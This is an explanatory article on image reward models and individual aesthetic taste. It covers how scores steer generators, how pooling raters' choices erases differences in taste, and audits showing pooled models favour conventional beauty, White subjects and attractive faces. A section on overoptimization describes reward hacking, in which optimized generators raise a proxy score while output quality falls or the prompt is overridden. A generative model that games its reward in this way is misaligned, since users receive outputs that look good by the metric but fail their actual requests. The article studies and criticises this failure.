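# Individual Aesthetic Taste and Personalized or Distributional Reward Models for Images

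## Image reward models and the raters behind them

An image reward model takes a picture, usually with the text request (the prompt) it was made from, and returns a score that stands in for human judgment. Developers use these scores to select, steer and train text-to-image generators. Most image reward models are pooled, meaning that developers train them on many people's ratings or choices without regard to who gave them, so a picture gets the same score for every viewer. Because tastes differ, per-user reward models return a score that depends on the viewer, and some other models predict how a group's ratings will be spread out.

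### What a generator does with a score

Many current generators are diffusion models. In training, a diffusion model learns to remove noise that developers have added to existing pictures. To make a new picture, it starts from random noise and removes a little at each step, guided by the prompt. *ImageReward* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) tracked a generator that worked in 40 steps and found that the scores of good and bad pictures separated clearly only after about step 30. Different starting noise gives a different picture, so a single prompt can produce many results, some much better than others.

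The reward model ranks images. Su, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Visual Reasoning in Text-to-Image Reward Modeling*, write it as a function r(x, c) that takes a picture x and a prompt c and returns a single number. Developers use that number in three main ways.

The simplest way to use a reward model is to generate several pictures and keep the one with the highest score, which is called best-of-n selection. Kirstain, Polyak and colleagues (2023), in *Pick-a-Pic*, varied the starting noise and added different stock phrases to the user's prompt, then kept the picture their reward model scored highest. Human raters preferred these pictures to the generator's ordinary output 71.4% of the time. The method wastes computation because it discards most of the pictures it generates. Xu and colleagues show examples that took 64 attempts.

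A developer can also search over prompts. In *Personalizing Text-to-Image Generation to Individual Taste*, Maerten, Verwiebe and colleagues (2026) had a language model write 20 variations of a prompt. They generated images from each, scored them and fed the best prompt into the next round, for up to five rounds. This method works with any score, including one specific to a particular person. *Text-to-Image Prompt Optimization for Unseen Rewards* (2025) shows the same starting prompt optimized separately for two users.

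The most drastic use is fine-tuning, which changes the generator itself. Su and colleagues give the usual objective as

maximize: average of r(x, c) − β · KL(new generator ‖ original generator)

The first term pushes the generator towards pictures with high scores. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the new generator's output has drifted from the original's, and β sets how heavily that drift is penalized. Some methods use reinforcement learning, in which the generator produces images, the reward model scores them, and the generator is adjusted accordingly. Xu and colleagues instead passed the reward model's gradient, the direction in which the score improves, directly back into the generator through one of the last ten denoising steps.

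The survey *When Optimization Meets Human Intent* (Yan and Cheng, 2026) distinguishes changes to the model, which affect everything it makes afterwards, from interventions in a single generation. This matters for individual taste because a company that fine-tunes one generator on one pooled score gives every customer the same model, whereas selection and prompt search can start afresh for each person.

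### Scores, choices and the people who gave them

Image reward models learn from raters who either score each picture, say from 1 to 10, or choose between two pictures. Kirstain and colleagues collected choices through a web application in which the user typed a prompt, saw two pictures, and picked one or declared a tie. After each choice, a new picture replaced the rejected one. Xu and colleagues had annotators rank four to nine pictures for the same prompt and broke each ranking into pairs, so nine pictures could yield up to 36 comparisons.

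A choice contains no number, and the standard way to get one out of it is the Bradley–Terry formula, which dates from 1952. It supposes that each picture has a hidden score and that the gap between two scores fixes the odds of a choice:

P(A chosen over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Equal scores give a probability of 50%. A gap of 1 gives about 73%, and a gap of 2 about 88%. Training adjusts the reward model to make the choices people made as probable as possible. Only gaps matter, so adding 100 to every score would not change the probabilities.

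When the data come from many raters, the formula cannot distinguish indecision within each rater from disagreement between raters. If 60% of the recorded choices favour A, the best-fitting gap is about 0.41, whether every rater picks A six times in ten or six raters in ten always pick A and the other four never do. The difference matters when deciding which picture to show to whom.

The best-known reward models differ in their raters as much as in their engineering. Christoph Schuhmann's LAION aesthetic predictor (2022) rates an image from 1 to 10 without using the prompt. ImageReward (2023) was trained on about 137,000 comparisons by trained annotators, who agreed with one another only 65% of the time. Kirstain and colleagues trained PickScore (2023) on the preferences of their application's users. The Human Preference Score (HPS) family also began in 2023, and its second version used about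 798,000 comparisons. *HPSv3* (Ma, Shui and colleagues, 2025) introduced the third version, which used 1.17 million.

In *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment*, Taylor, Agnew and colleagues (2026) traced the LAION predictor's three sources of ratings. The largest, AVA, came from an English-language photography competition website. The other two were SAC, where the 50 most active volunteers supplied 87.4% of the ratings, and LAION-Logos, which only 18 volunteers rated. Schuhmann explained in a video that he chose how much weight to give each collection by his own taste. Yet the predictor was later used to select training pictures for the earliest versions of Stable Diffusion, a widely used open image generator.

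HPSv3 used a far more careful procedure, designed to secure agreement among annotators. Twenty professional artists judged 600 pairs of pictures, and candidates for annotation work had to match the established answer on at least 16 of 20 pairs drawn from that set. Between 9 and 19 of the successful candidates then judged each pair in the main collection, and Ma and colleagues trained on the pairs where confidence among annotators exceeded 95%. A further portion of the data, users' own selections on the image service Midjourney, bypassed this filter. The filter is a sensible way to remove careless answers, but it also removes pairs on which careful people want different things, so a model cannot learn about those differences in taste from the filtered data.

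Reward models sometimes pool raters' choices even when the data would allow them to be separated by rater. Pick-a-Pic, the dataset used to train PickScore, includes anonymous user identifiers, and *Personalize at Test Time* (2026) uses them to regroup the choices into individual histories.

### Three things a model can predict

Take two pictures, D and E, and a ten-point scale that allows half points. Half the raters give D a 9 and the other half give it a 3. Everyone gives E a 6.5. A developer who wants to train a reward model on these ratings can choose among three targets:

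| Target | Image D | Image E |
|---|---|---|
| Average rating | 6 | 6.5 |
| Distribution of ratings | half 9, half 3 | all 6.5 |
| One person's rating | 9 or 3, depending on the person | 6.5 |

A model that predicts average ratings perfectly ranks E first, so everyone gets E and mean satisfaction is 6.5. If each person gets their own favourite instead, half get D and half get E, and the mean rises to (9 + 6.5) / 2 = 7.75. Giving people their favourites is better even if one person's 9 may not equal another's and averaging across people is therefore dubious. Those who prefer D are more satisfied by their own ratings, and nobody else is worse off, because they still get E.

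Choices do even worse than scores here. Half the raters choose D over E and half choose E over D, so the Bradley–Terry formula assigns the two pictures equal scores, and a filter for high agreement discards the pair. The crowd's favourite can also depend on whether raters are asked to choose or to score. If D's admirers made up 55% of the raters, D would win on choices, but E would still have the higher average rating (D's average would be 6.3).

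The distribution of ratings lies between the other targets. It gives a probability for each possible rating, and the average is the sum of each rating multiplied by its probability, which for D is 0.5 × 9 + 0.5 × 3 = 6. The distribution doesn't identify who belongs to which half, but it does show that D divides people, which is enough reason to offer both pictures and let the user pick. AVA contains this information, with about 210 votes per picture, and its makers found that the pictures with the most divided votes tended to be unconventional. Taylor and colleagues point out that the LAION predictor's training reduced those votes to their averages.

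When a model outputs a distribution of scores, the spread may not represent differences between people. Jin, Cai and colleagues (2026) argue in *Z-Reward* that visual preference is better represented as a distribution of scores than as one number. But each of their training pictures usually has a single score, and they describe the predicted distribution as the model's uncertainty over neighbouring scores. That uncertainty can be high even when all raters agree on a picture, or low when the model predicts that they will disagree.

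A per-user reward model predicts one person's rating. Researchers who work on photographs have long called this personalized aesthetics assessment, as opposed to generic aesthetics assessment, which predicts a group's average rating or the pooled histogram of its ratings. Score distributions and per-user scores both keep differences between raters that an average removes.

In image generation, "personalization" also commonly means inserting a given subject, such as the user's own dog, into new pictures. DreamBooth and Textual Inversion do this from a few photographs of the subject. This is a separate problem from modelling taste. Maerten and colleagues distinguish what appears in a picture from how the picture looks, feels and is composed. Photographs of the dog do not show whether its owner would prefer it in pale watercolour or under hard studio light.

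### When the score stops tracking judgment

So far we have assumed that the reward model predicts its target correctly. Real reward models make mistakes, and optimization selects for them. If a developer generates a thousand pictures and keeps the one with the highest score, that picture is likely to be good, but the reward model is also likely to overrate it.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, studied this effect in language models. They distinguish the proxy reward, the score that the developer optimizes, from the gold reward, the judgment it stands for. Because human judgments are expensive, they used a large reward model in place of human raters and trained smaller proxy models to imitate it. Under light optimization both rewards rose. Under heavier optimization the proxy reward kept rising while the gold reward peaked and then fell.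 Overoptimization means optimizing a generator past that peak. The proxy–gold gap, the distance between the two curves, is how far the quality people get falls short of the quality the score indicates.

For best-of-n selection, they found that a short formula fits the gold reward:

gold reward = d(α − βd)

Here d is the square root of the KL divergence from the original generator, so it grows as the developer selects harder. The constant α sets the initial rate of gain, and β sets how quickly that gain shrinks as d increases. The gold reward peaks at d = α/(2β). At d = α/β the output is back to the quality it had before any optimization, and beyond that point it is worse.

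Simple random error in the proxy does not explain the fall. Gao and colleagues show that if error and quality are independent and both normally distributed, selecting on the proxy still improves the gold reward, though more slowly than it raises the proxy score. The fall must therefore involve another kind of error, such as error that grows as outputs become less like anything the raters saw.

Research on image generation usually calls the same problem reward hacking. *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* (Hong, Kao and colleagues, 2026) defines it as optimizing an imperfect proxy at the expense of the true objective. In a typical case from *Pref-GRPO* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025), the scores rose throughout training while the images took on an unnaturally dark style.

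Overoptimization and averaging are separate faults. If "gold" means the average judgment, a model that predicts the average perfectly has no proxy–gold gap. Yet in the example of D and E, using that model still means that people who would have given D a 9 don't get to see it. If "gold" means the judgment of the person looking at the picture, the pooled model is wrong even before optimization.

Two questions remain. The first is what averaging over raters erases, and how much of it viewers would miss. The second is whether plural targets are more robust than averages when a developer optimizes a generator hard against them. They might be, because a flaw that raises the pooled score, such as garish colour, may not raise every individual's score. But Gao and colleagues found that reward models trained on more comparisons were less prone to overoptimization, and one person can supply only a tiny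 fraction of the data a crowd can. The raters recruited by Maerten and colleagues scored 365 pictures each on average, compared with the 1.17 million comparisons behind HPSv3.

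## Measuring how much of taste is individual

When two people rate the same picture differently, their tastes may differ, or one of them may have been tired, hurried or undecided. Averaging over raters is harmless if they disagree only through carelessness or indecision, but it also hides any lasting differences in taste. Psychologists separate lasting differences from momentary ones by having people rate the same images twice.

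### Rating every image twice

The psychologist Johannes Hönekopp brought this method to the study of beauty in 2006. He borrowed it from generalizability theory, a branch of statistics concerned with how far test scores can be trusted. A group of people rates a set of images, and some days later the same people rate the same images again. The researcher treats each rating as a sum:

rating = overall mean + image + person + person × image + session + error

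The image term is how far a picture's rating, averaged across raters, is above or below the average for all pictures. The person term is how generous a rater is across all the pictures. The person × image term, or interaction, is how much more or less a rater likes a picture than its general appeal and the rater's generosity would predict. The session term is any overall shift in ratings between the two sessions. The full model also includes differences in that shift between people and between images, and the remaining variation is counted as error.

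A random-effects model treats the people and the images as samples from larger populations. It estimates how widely each term varies, which is called that term's variance component. The image component measures shared taste, and the person-by-image interaction component measures private taste.

If each person rates each picture only once, the model cannot separate the interaction from the error. Suppose a picture averages 4 on a seven-point scale, and a rater whose scores are usually about average gives it a 6. The two extra points may reflect her taste or a passing mood. If she gives it another 6 a week later, taste is the more likely explanation, while a 4 would suggest noise. With thousands of repeated ratings, the model estimates the interaction from the deviations that recur and treats the rest as error.

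Hönekopp condensed the result into a beholder index, which is private taste as a share of private and shared taste together. He gave two versions:

bi1 = interaction / (interaction + image)

bi2 = (interaction + person) / (interaction + person + image)

An index of 0 means that all stable taste is shared, and an index of 1 means that none is. Unlike bi1, bi2 includes the person term, which reflects how generously someone rates pictures overall. This generosity is part of taste if people who rate everything highly also enjoy everything, but they may just favour the top of the scale. For reward models, bi1 is more useful because generosity raises a person's ratings of all pictures equally, so it doesn't affect which one they would pick.

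### Abstract paintings and male faces

Leder, Goller and colleagues (2016), in *Private and Shared Taste in Art and Face Appreciation*, applied the method to 95 women, 100 abstract artworks and 100 photographs of men's faces. The women first saw each image for two seconds, to get a sense of the range, and then saw it again for five seconds and rated it from 1 to 7. They came back a week later and repeated the whole procedure. About half of them rated by their own taste, with these results:

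| Variance component | Artworks | Faces |
|---|---|---|
| Image (shared taste) | 0.460 | 1.179 |
| Person × image (private taste) | 1.342 | 0.677 |
| Person | 0.380 | 0.260 |
| Session and its interactions | 0.051 | 0.040 |
| Error | 0.653 | 0.480 |

For artworks, bi1 is 1.342 / (1.342 + 0.460) = 0.74. For faces, it is 0.677 / (0.677 + 1.179) = 0.36. The bi2 values are 0.79 for artworks and 0.44 for faces. Hönekopp's earlier study of women judging men's faces gave a similar bi1 of 0.37.

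About three quarters of stable taste in abstract art was private, compared with a little over a third for faces. The index behind these figures excludes error. Of all the variation in the artwork ratings, private taste accounted for 46.5%, shared taste for 15.9% and error for 22.6%.

The other women were asked to rate the images as they thought people in general would. For faces, the image component rose to 1.432 and bi1 fell to 0.27, as one might expect. For artworks, bi1 fell only to 0.68 and the image component did not rise (0.453). The interaction shrank, but the error grew from 0.653 to 0.789. The women seem to have set aside their own preferences without having a common standard to use instead. A developer who asks annotators to judge general appeal may likewise get noisier ratings for some kinds of picture, with no more agreement.

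### The best score a model could reach

Variance components also limit how well any model can predict one person's ratings. Leder and colleagues did not calculate these limits, but the limits follow from the table.

Imagine a perfect model of the average, one that gives the exact image term for every picture. Within a single person's ratings, generosity is a constant and cannot affect a correlation. The ratings then vary from picture to picture because of the image, the interaction and the error, and the model captures only the image. Its correlation with that person's ratings can reach

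√( image / (image + interaction + error) )

For the artworks this is √(0.460 / 2.455), or about 0.43. For the faces it is √(1.179 / 2.336), or about 0.71.

A perfect model of a person's stable taste would also capture the interaction, so the numerator includes both the image term and the interaction term. The limits become about 0.86 for artworks and 0.89 for faces. No model could close the remaining gap, because it comes from inconsistency in each person's own judgments.

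Tests of reward models often use pairwise accuracy instead, the share of image pairs in which a model picks the image that the person preferred. If ratings follow a normal distribution, a correlation of r corresponds to a pairwise accuracy of 1/2 + arcsin(r)/π on randomly drawn pairs, with the arcsine in radians. That gives the following limits:

| Perfect model of | Artworks | Faces |
|---|---|---|
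| The average rating | 0.43, or 64% of pairs | 0.71, or 75% of pairs |
| One person's stable taste | 0.86, or 83% of pairs | 0.89, or 85% of pairs |

Modelling individuals could therefore raise accuracy by as much as about 18 percentage points for abstract art and 10 for faces. If a pooled model picks the painting an individual viewer prefers only 64% of the time, its only flaw may be that it predicts the group's average taste. These figures are for a typical person, and a pooled model will do better for someone with conventional taste but could do worse than guessing for someone with very unusual taste.

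If each woman had rated every image many times, averaging her answers would have removed nearly all the error. The limit for a model of her own taste would then approach 1, but the limit for a model of the group's average would rise only to about 0.51 for artworks and 0.80 for faces.

Other data give similar figures. Higashi (2026), in *The shape of individual differences in judgment*, used LAPIS, a large set of artwork ratings, to predict each person's ratings from the average that other raters gave the same works, and found a mean correlation of 0.44. Bruder, Frieler and Larrouy-Maestri (2024), in *Appreciation of singing and speaking voices is highly idiosyncratic*, recalculated a similar measure from data that Vessel and colleagues had published, and got 0.31 for artworks, 0.38 for building exteriors, 0.40 for interiors, 0.60 for landscapes and 0.85 for faces. People ask image generators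 for all of these, so a pooled reward model that serves users well on portraits may serve them poorly on interiors.

### Why a reliable average does not show agreement

Researchers often defend an average rating by reporting Cronbach's alpha, which estimates how closely the averages would match those of another, similar group of raters. Leder and colleagues found that two women's ratings of the artworks correlated at only about 0.2 on average, even though alpha was 0.92, which most people would read as strong agreement.

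Both figures are correct. Alpha depends on the number of raters, n, as well as on the typical correlation between two of them, r:

alpha = n·r / (1 + (n − 1)·r)

With r = 0.2 and 47 raters, roughly half of the women, alpha is 0.92. It would be 0.56 with 5 raters and 0.98 with about 210, the number of votes per picture in AVA, even though any two raters would agree no more than before. Averaging over more raters cancels out their individual differences, so the average becomes a very precise measure of the shared part of taste, however small that part is.

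People also disagree about the beauty of everyday photographs, even though their average ratings are stable. Brielmann and Pelli (2019), in *Intense Beauty Requires Intense Pleasure*, had 757 people each rate the beauty of 225 images from OASIS, an open collection of 900 photographs of animals, objects, people and scenes. When the researchers split the raters into random halves, the averages from the two halves correlated at 0.976. Two individual raters correlated at 0.40 on average, and some pairs had opposite preferences. A model trained on OASIS averages could predict the averages of new raters almost perfectly and still predict an individual's ratings only moderately well.

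Brielmann and Pelli also ran a small follow-up in which 59 people rated 45 images twice. They concluded that shared taste accounted for 19% of the variation, private taste for 58% and noise for 23%, which would make three quarters of stable taste private. But these percentages come from squared correlations, so they are not comparable with a beholder index. In the random-effects model, the correlation between two people's ratings is already the shared fraction of the variance. For the abstract artworks that fraction is 0.460 / 2.455 = 0.19, in line with the observed correlation of about 0.2. Squaring it makes the shared fraction look much smaller, and would raise the private share of taste in abstract art from 74% to about 93%.

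Without the squaring, private taste makes up roughly 55% of stable taste in the OASIS data. Even that may be too high, because the 59 people gave both ratings in one session and some may have remembered their earlier answers.

The choice of method may also explain some of the numbers reported elsewhere. *Aesthetic experience models human learning* (Starr, 2023) cites an analysis by Vessel and colleagues in which the shared part of repeatable variation was 66% for faces, 29% for landscapes and 8% for artworks. The order agrees with the other studies, but the percentages are less reliable.

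### What art training changes

The idea that people with enough practice and knowledge would agree about art goes back at least to David Hume. If it is right, developers could get around private taste by hiring experts. In *Warm, lively, rough?*, Specker, Forster and colleagues (2020) tested 50 art history students and, as lay people, 50 psychology students. Both groups rated three abstract works, by Wassily Kandinsky, Joan Miró and Fritz Winter, on 14 scales, then again at least two days later.

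For liking, bi1 was 0.81 among the art history students and 0.91 among the lay people. This small difference was in the expected direction, but it did not hold across the other scales. The art history students agreed more than the lay people about whether a work looked heavy or light (0.38 against 0.51) but much less about whether it looked passive or active (0.94 against 0.61). The main exception was when the researchers showed only the black lines taken from each work, and the art history students agreed more on 12 of the 14 scales.

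The kind of question affected bi1 far more than training did. Across all 100 students, bi1 was 0.34 for warm or cold and 0.41 for happy or sad, but 0.86 for liking and 0.97 for interest. People can largely agree that a painting looks warm and still disagree about whether they like it. Pooled models should therefore be better suited to predicting how pictures look than which pictures people like. Specker and colleagues caution that practising artists, who work with lines and colours every day, might have answered differently from students of art history.

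### How the measurement goes wrong

The beholder index depends on which images the researcher chooses. If the images are all about equally good, people have little to agree on, and private taste accounts for most of the remaining variation. If the spread in the 100 faces' general attractiveness were cut by half, the image component would fall to a quarter of its value, from 1.179 to about 0.295. With the interaction unchanged, bi1 would rise from 0.36 to 0.70, even though no one's taste had changed.

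Leder and colleagues guarded against this by testing the images on other people beforehand and choosing a mixture of liked and disliked ones. Specker and colleagues used only three, deliberately similar works, so their high figures for liking should not be compared with the 0.74. *Determinants of Shared and Idiosyncratic Contributions to Judgments of Faces* (2023) directly confirms the effect, reporting more shared variance when the faces were more diverse. It also reports more shared variance when people answered yes or no instead of using a scale with several points, so the form of the question affects the result.

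This is a problem for best-of-n selection, because images made from one prompt resemble one another far more than 100 different paintings do. Once the obvious failures are removed, the choice among the rest may depend more on individual taste than any of these figures suggest.

The choice of raters matters just as much. The women in the 2016 study were heterosexual, aged 19 to 33 and mostly psychology students in Vienna, and none was an art expert. Higashi compared the 553 LAPIS raters with 129 people, mainly university students in Japan and China, who rated 2,345 of the same artworks. He measured how much better a model predicted people's ratings when it could weight image features differently for each person. The correlation rose by 0.123 for the LAPIS raters but by only 0.028 for the other group. The difference remained when he cut the LAPIS data to the same size. With only two samples,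 he could not say whether culture, age, recruitment or the rating scale was responsible.

Most published indices come without error bars. Estimates of variance components usually have a lopsided distribution, so a simple plus-or-minus figure would be misleading, and Leder and colleagues gave none. They therefore could not test whether 0.74 and 0.36 differ by more than chance, though the match with Hönekopp's result for faces is reassuring. When Specker and colleagues repeated their experiment with 50 new lay people, bi1 fell from 0.91 to 0.85 for liking and rose from 0.61 to 0.80 for passive or active. They advise asking only whether an index is above or below 0.5.

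That advice may be too cautious for larger studies. Statisticians can put intervals around variance components using methods such as the bootstrap, which repeats the calculation on many random resamples of the data. Li (2023), in *Which method is optimal for estimating variance components and their variability*, compared four methods on simulated data. All four worked when the ratings were normally distributed, but the traditional formula could be very inaccurate for yes-or-no answers.

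### Larger datasets and generated images

Newer datasets have many more raters and images than the laboratory studies, but most of their raters saw each image only once. When Higashi removed each rater's average and each image's average from the ratings, the remainder made up 62% of the variance for the LAPIS artworks, 49% and 46% for two collections of photographs, and 47% for a set of faces. Each remainder contains both private taste and noise. In the own-taste ratings of abstract art from Vienna, the same remainder would be 69%, about two thirds of it private taste, but there is no reason to assume the other datasets divide the same way.

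Higashi also asked what form the differences take, which a variance component cannot show. People might agree on what is good and differ only in how much each quality matters to them, or some might prefer what others dislike. For faces, he found no clear sign of reversed preferences. For the LAPIS artworks, raters differed mainly in how much they favoured figurative over abstract work, and 28% leaned the opposite way from the group as a whole. Preferences varied continuously, with most people near the middle, rather than splitting into separate groups. For raters who leaned the opposite way, an average score ranks the pictures backwards along this dimension.

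No one seems to have published a full variance partition for AI-generated images, but two studies come close. Li, Zhang and Feng (2026), in *Artistic-Value Descriptions Are Associated with Higher Aesthetic Ratings than Social-Value Descriptions*, had 61 people each rate 40 AI-generated variants of classical paintings, but only once, so private taste cannot be separated from noise. In *Measuring Preferred Representation in AI-generated Images with Community Scorers* (2026), one annotator re-rated a batch of generated images after six months. The two sets of ratings had a weighted kappa of 0.54 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect), and most changes were between neighbouring scores. This gives some idea of the noise, but not of how much people differ, because only one person re-rated the images.

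ImageReward's annotators agreed 65% of the time, which under the arcsine formula corresponds to a correlation of about 0.45 between two annotators. That is closer to the women's agreement about faces than about abstract art. But the annotators were also judging whether each picture matched its prompt, and people may agree on that more readily than on beauty. About 55% of the variation in their judgments is unshared, and only repeated judgments by the same people could show how much of that is taste.

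## Checking what a pooled reward model favours

When raters disagree, a reward model trained on their pooled choices still produces a single ranking. Developers rarely choose a rule for settling the disagreements, but the Bradley–Terry formula has one built in. What a trained model favours also depends on the raters, the pictures and the question they answered, so researchers have begun to audit the models themselves.

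### How pooled choices add up

In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) call anything that affects a rater's choice but is missing from the model's input, such as who the rater is, "hidden context". They proved that when there is hidden context, the Bradley–Terry formula ranks options by their Borda count, the average share of comparisons that an option wins against its rivals. The proof assumes unlimited data and equally frequent comparisons of every pair.

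Borda count is an old voting rule, and it doesn't always elect the majority's favourite. Suppose that three raters rank picture A over B over C, and two rank B over C over A. If each of the five judges every pair once, the wins are as follows:

| Picture | Against A | Against B | Against C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| B | 2 | – | 5 | 7 |
| C | 2 | 0 | – | 2 |

B comes first, though three of the five raters prefer A to B. Fitting the Bradley–Terry formula to these 15 choices gives scores of about 0.31 for B, 0 for A and −1.24 for C. The fitted model therefore gives a 58% chance that a rater picks B over A, when only 40% of the raters do.

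B leads because the comparisons include C, which every rater ranks below B. A would come first if the developer showed each pair containing C less than half as often as the pair of A and B, with no change in anyone's taste. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) shows that more data does not remove this dependence on which options raters compare. The same dependence affects direct preference optimization, a method that trains a generator on people's choices without a separate reward model.

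B may still be the better picture to show if everyone has to see the same one, since two raters put A last and nobody puts B last. Whether it is better depends on how strongly people feel, which choices between two pictures do not record. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that an option's Borda count equals its average percentile in the raters' own rankings. A rater's top picture therefore counts the same whether they adore it or only narrowly prefer it.

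A pooled reward model can favour options that nobody likes much. In an example from Shirali and colleagues, a third of users value long summaries at 4, medium ones at 1 and short ones at 0. Another third value short ones at 4, medium ones at 1 and long ones at 0. The rest value medium ones at 1 and the others at 0. Long and short summaries each average 1.33 and medium ones average 1, yet medium summaries rank first when the choices are pooled, winning 50.3% of their comparisons. The equivalent in images would be a picture that most people find pleasant but few like a lot.

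Pooled choices rank pictures by average liking if opinions are spread around the average in the same way for every picture. The votes in AVA suggest that photographs don't meet this condition, since unconventional ones divided voters more. Both papers prove that when the condition fails, no method can reliably recover average liking from anonymous choices, however many there are. Shirali and colleagues found that just two choices from each rater allow a partial correction.

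HPSv3's agreement filter would keep only the five raters' unanimous choice of B over C, so the model would learn nothing about A, the majority's favourite. Ma and colleagues treat high agreement as a sign of good data, and report average agreement of 76.5% in their dataset, compared with 59.9% in the one used for HPSv2. The newer dataset's images vary more in quality, which makes many of the choices easier and probably explains some of the increase.

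### Prompts for unconventional pictures

In *Position*, Guo, Qian and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when a user asks for an image most people would call ugly. They took 300 captions from COCO, a standard collection of captioned photographs, and had a language model rewrite each one to ask for two to four traits that raters usually mark down, such as poor lighting, clashing colours or a gloomy mood. Several generators then made one picture from the original caption and one from the rewritten prompt.

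Each reward model scored both pictures against the rewritten prompt and was correct if it gave the higher score to the picture that fitted the prompt better. Another model labelled which picture that was, and its labels agreed well with human judgments (a weighted kappa of 0.80). The comparison included MPS, another pooled reward model, as well as CLIP and BLIP, which are trained to match pictures with text rather than to predict preferences.

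| Model | Correct choices |
|---|---|
| BLIP | 96.5% |
| CLIP | 91.3% |
| PickScore | 85.1% |
| HPS, first version | 83.5% |
| ImageReward | 76.2% |
| MPS | 70.6% |
| HPSv2.1 | 56.5% |
| HPSv3 | 38.1% |

Guessing would give 50%, so HPSv3 did worse than chance. Several of the others were built from CLIP or BLIP, and training on preferences seems to have weakened an ability the original models had. HPSv3 was built on a different, more capable model, so its poor result is even less likely to come from misunderstanding the prompts.

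The published figures imply that the unconventional picture was the correct answer in nearly every pair, so a model that simply favoured ugly pictures would also have scored well. The test is best read as measuring whether a model favours the prompt or conventional beauty when the two conflict.

A narrower test gave a similar result. The researchers generated happy faces and edited them to look angry, fearful or sad, changing as little else as they could. Given a prompt that described the negative emotion, HPSv3 scored the matching face higher than the happy one for only 19% of the angry faces, 32% of the fearful ones and 44% of the sad ones. BLIP did so for 96%, 79% and 95%.

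They also collected 2,928 photographs from AVA that deliberately used blur, grain or odd exposure, and generated a clean picture of the same subject for each. HPSv3 scored the clean picture 5.9 points higher on average, on a scale of roughly 0 to 15, even though the prompt asked for the photographer's effect.

The same lean appears in generators trained on such scores. DanceFlux is a version of the generator Flux fine-tuned partly on HPSv2.1. For about 64% of the rewritten prompts, its new picture fitted the request no better than its picture for the original caption. Flux Krea, which its developers tuned to their own team's taste, did best in the Flux family. That might be evidence for tuning to a particular taste rather than a pooled one, but Flux Krea also started from a less heavily tuned base model, which could explain the difference.

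### Traits that the prompt leaves open

A prompt such as "a photo of a doctor" does not mention race or gender, so optimizing the picture's quality should ideally change neither. Abdel Magid, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Bias at the End of the Score*, checked this with ReNO, a method that leaves the generator unchanged and adjusts its starting noise step by step to raise the reward model's score.

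The researchers first searched for starting noise that made the generator produce, for example, an Asian woman from the neutral prompt. They then optimized the picture to maximize its score. Before and after, they classified the person's apparent race and gender by comparing the picture with photographs of people who had stated their own race and gender. Of the pictures that did not start as White, 89.2% ended up classified as White with HPS, 76.1% with ImageReward and 36.2% with CLIP. Pictures that started as White nearly always stayed White. When the researchers minimized the scores instead, non-White faces mostly kept their classification.

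When prompts did state race and gender, optimization also sexualized women more than men. Optimizing for PickScore raised the share of pictures that a classifier flagged as unsafe for work by an average of 19 percentage points for female subjects and 7 for male ones.

The researchers tested whether the scores themselves favoured some groups by using counterfactual images, which differ mainly in the race or gender of the person shown. They regressed each model's score on race, gender and the combination of the two. HPS and ImageReward ranked White subjects highest and Asian subjects lowest, even when the prompt was unflattering, such as "dishonest". When the prompt named an occupation, the gap between men's and women's scores tracked the share of workers in that job who are women in the United States. But men also outscored women in many mostly female jobs, while women did not outscore men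 in mostly male ones.

These measurements have weaknesses. The counterfactual images sometimes also differ in earrings, facial hair or background. The classifier of race and gender relies on CLIP, one of the models being audited, so some of its errors may correlate with the bias it is meant to detect. Still, the drift during optimization and the gaps in the scores suggest the same bias, and the score gaps do not depend on the classifier.

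### Attractive faces

Mannering, Huang and Prügel-Bennett (2026), in *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards*, studied the raters as well as the models. They asked 47 people to rank sets of four faces, either by "image fidelity/quality" or by "aesthetic preference", and then to rate how attractive they found each face. The participants believed all the faces were AI-generated, but half were real photographs.

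The main analysis compared only the two real photographs in each set, which should be about equally faithful. Participants tended to give the higher rank to the one they found more attractive, whether they were told to rank by fidelity (p = 0.0018) or by preference (p = 0.0006). The effect was stronger under the preference instruction (p = 0.028). Participants rated attractiveness after ranking the faces, so some may have adjusted their ratings to fit their rankings.

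The researchers then looked for the same tendency in reward models. They edited 100 photographs along 40 facial attributes, one at a time, to make 16,000 pictures, and measured how closely the strength of each edit tracked the score. "Attractive" had the strongest correlation of all 40 attributes for four of the five models trained on human preferences:

| Model | Correlation with "attractive" |
|---|---|
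| HPSv2.1 | 0.68 |
| PickScore | 0.64 |
| HPSv3 | 0.52 |
| MPS | 0.49 |
| ImageReward | 0.30 (fourth strongest) |

Attractiveness was not among the five strongest attributes for CLIP or the LAION predictor. HPSv2.1 and PickScore were built on CLIP, so they probably learned to favour attractiveness from preference data. ImageReward's instructions to annotators stressed fidelity over personal preference, which may explain its weaker correlation. Editing an image for attractiveness can change other things, but HPSv3's scores also correlated with attractiveness at 0.35 in each of two sets of unedited photographs.

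Optimization can make the bias override the prompt. The generator PixArt-α initially produced images that matched the prompt "a photo of an unattractive face", with an average predicted attractiveness of 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1. After 20 steps of optimization against HPSv2.1, the average was 0.87.

Public leaderboards rank image generators by people's choices between pairs of pictures, often using Elo ratings, which use the same formula as Bradley–Terry scores. Mannering and colleagues simulated such a contest from their participants' rankings. Attractive AI-generated faces scored about 124 Elo points higher than less attractive real faces, equivalent to winning 67% of the time. When the real faces were more attractive, they led by only about 12 points, but the gap in attractiveness was also much smaller (10 points out of 100, compared with 34). The simulation used hand-picked match-ups,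 so it shows that attractiveness can skew leaderboard rankings, but not how much it skews them in practice.

### Age, saturation and abstract art

Maerten and colleagues found a possible difference between age groups while testing PAMELA, their per-user reward model. They averaged the user embeddings (vectors that represent each person's taste) of everyone in an age group and optimized prompts for that average user. Pictures steered towards younger users were consistently more saturated. They infer that the vivid colour favoured by pooled models is not a universal mark of quality, and that these models overfit to the tastes of the dominant groups among their raters.

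The evidence for this is indirect. The researchers inferred the difference from pictures that their own model had steered, and did not ask new groups of younger and older people to rate pictures of varying saturation. The model might have exaggerated a small difference in its training data.

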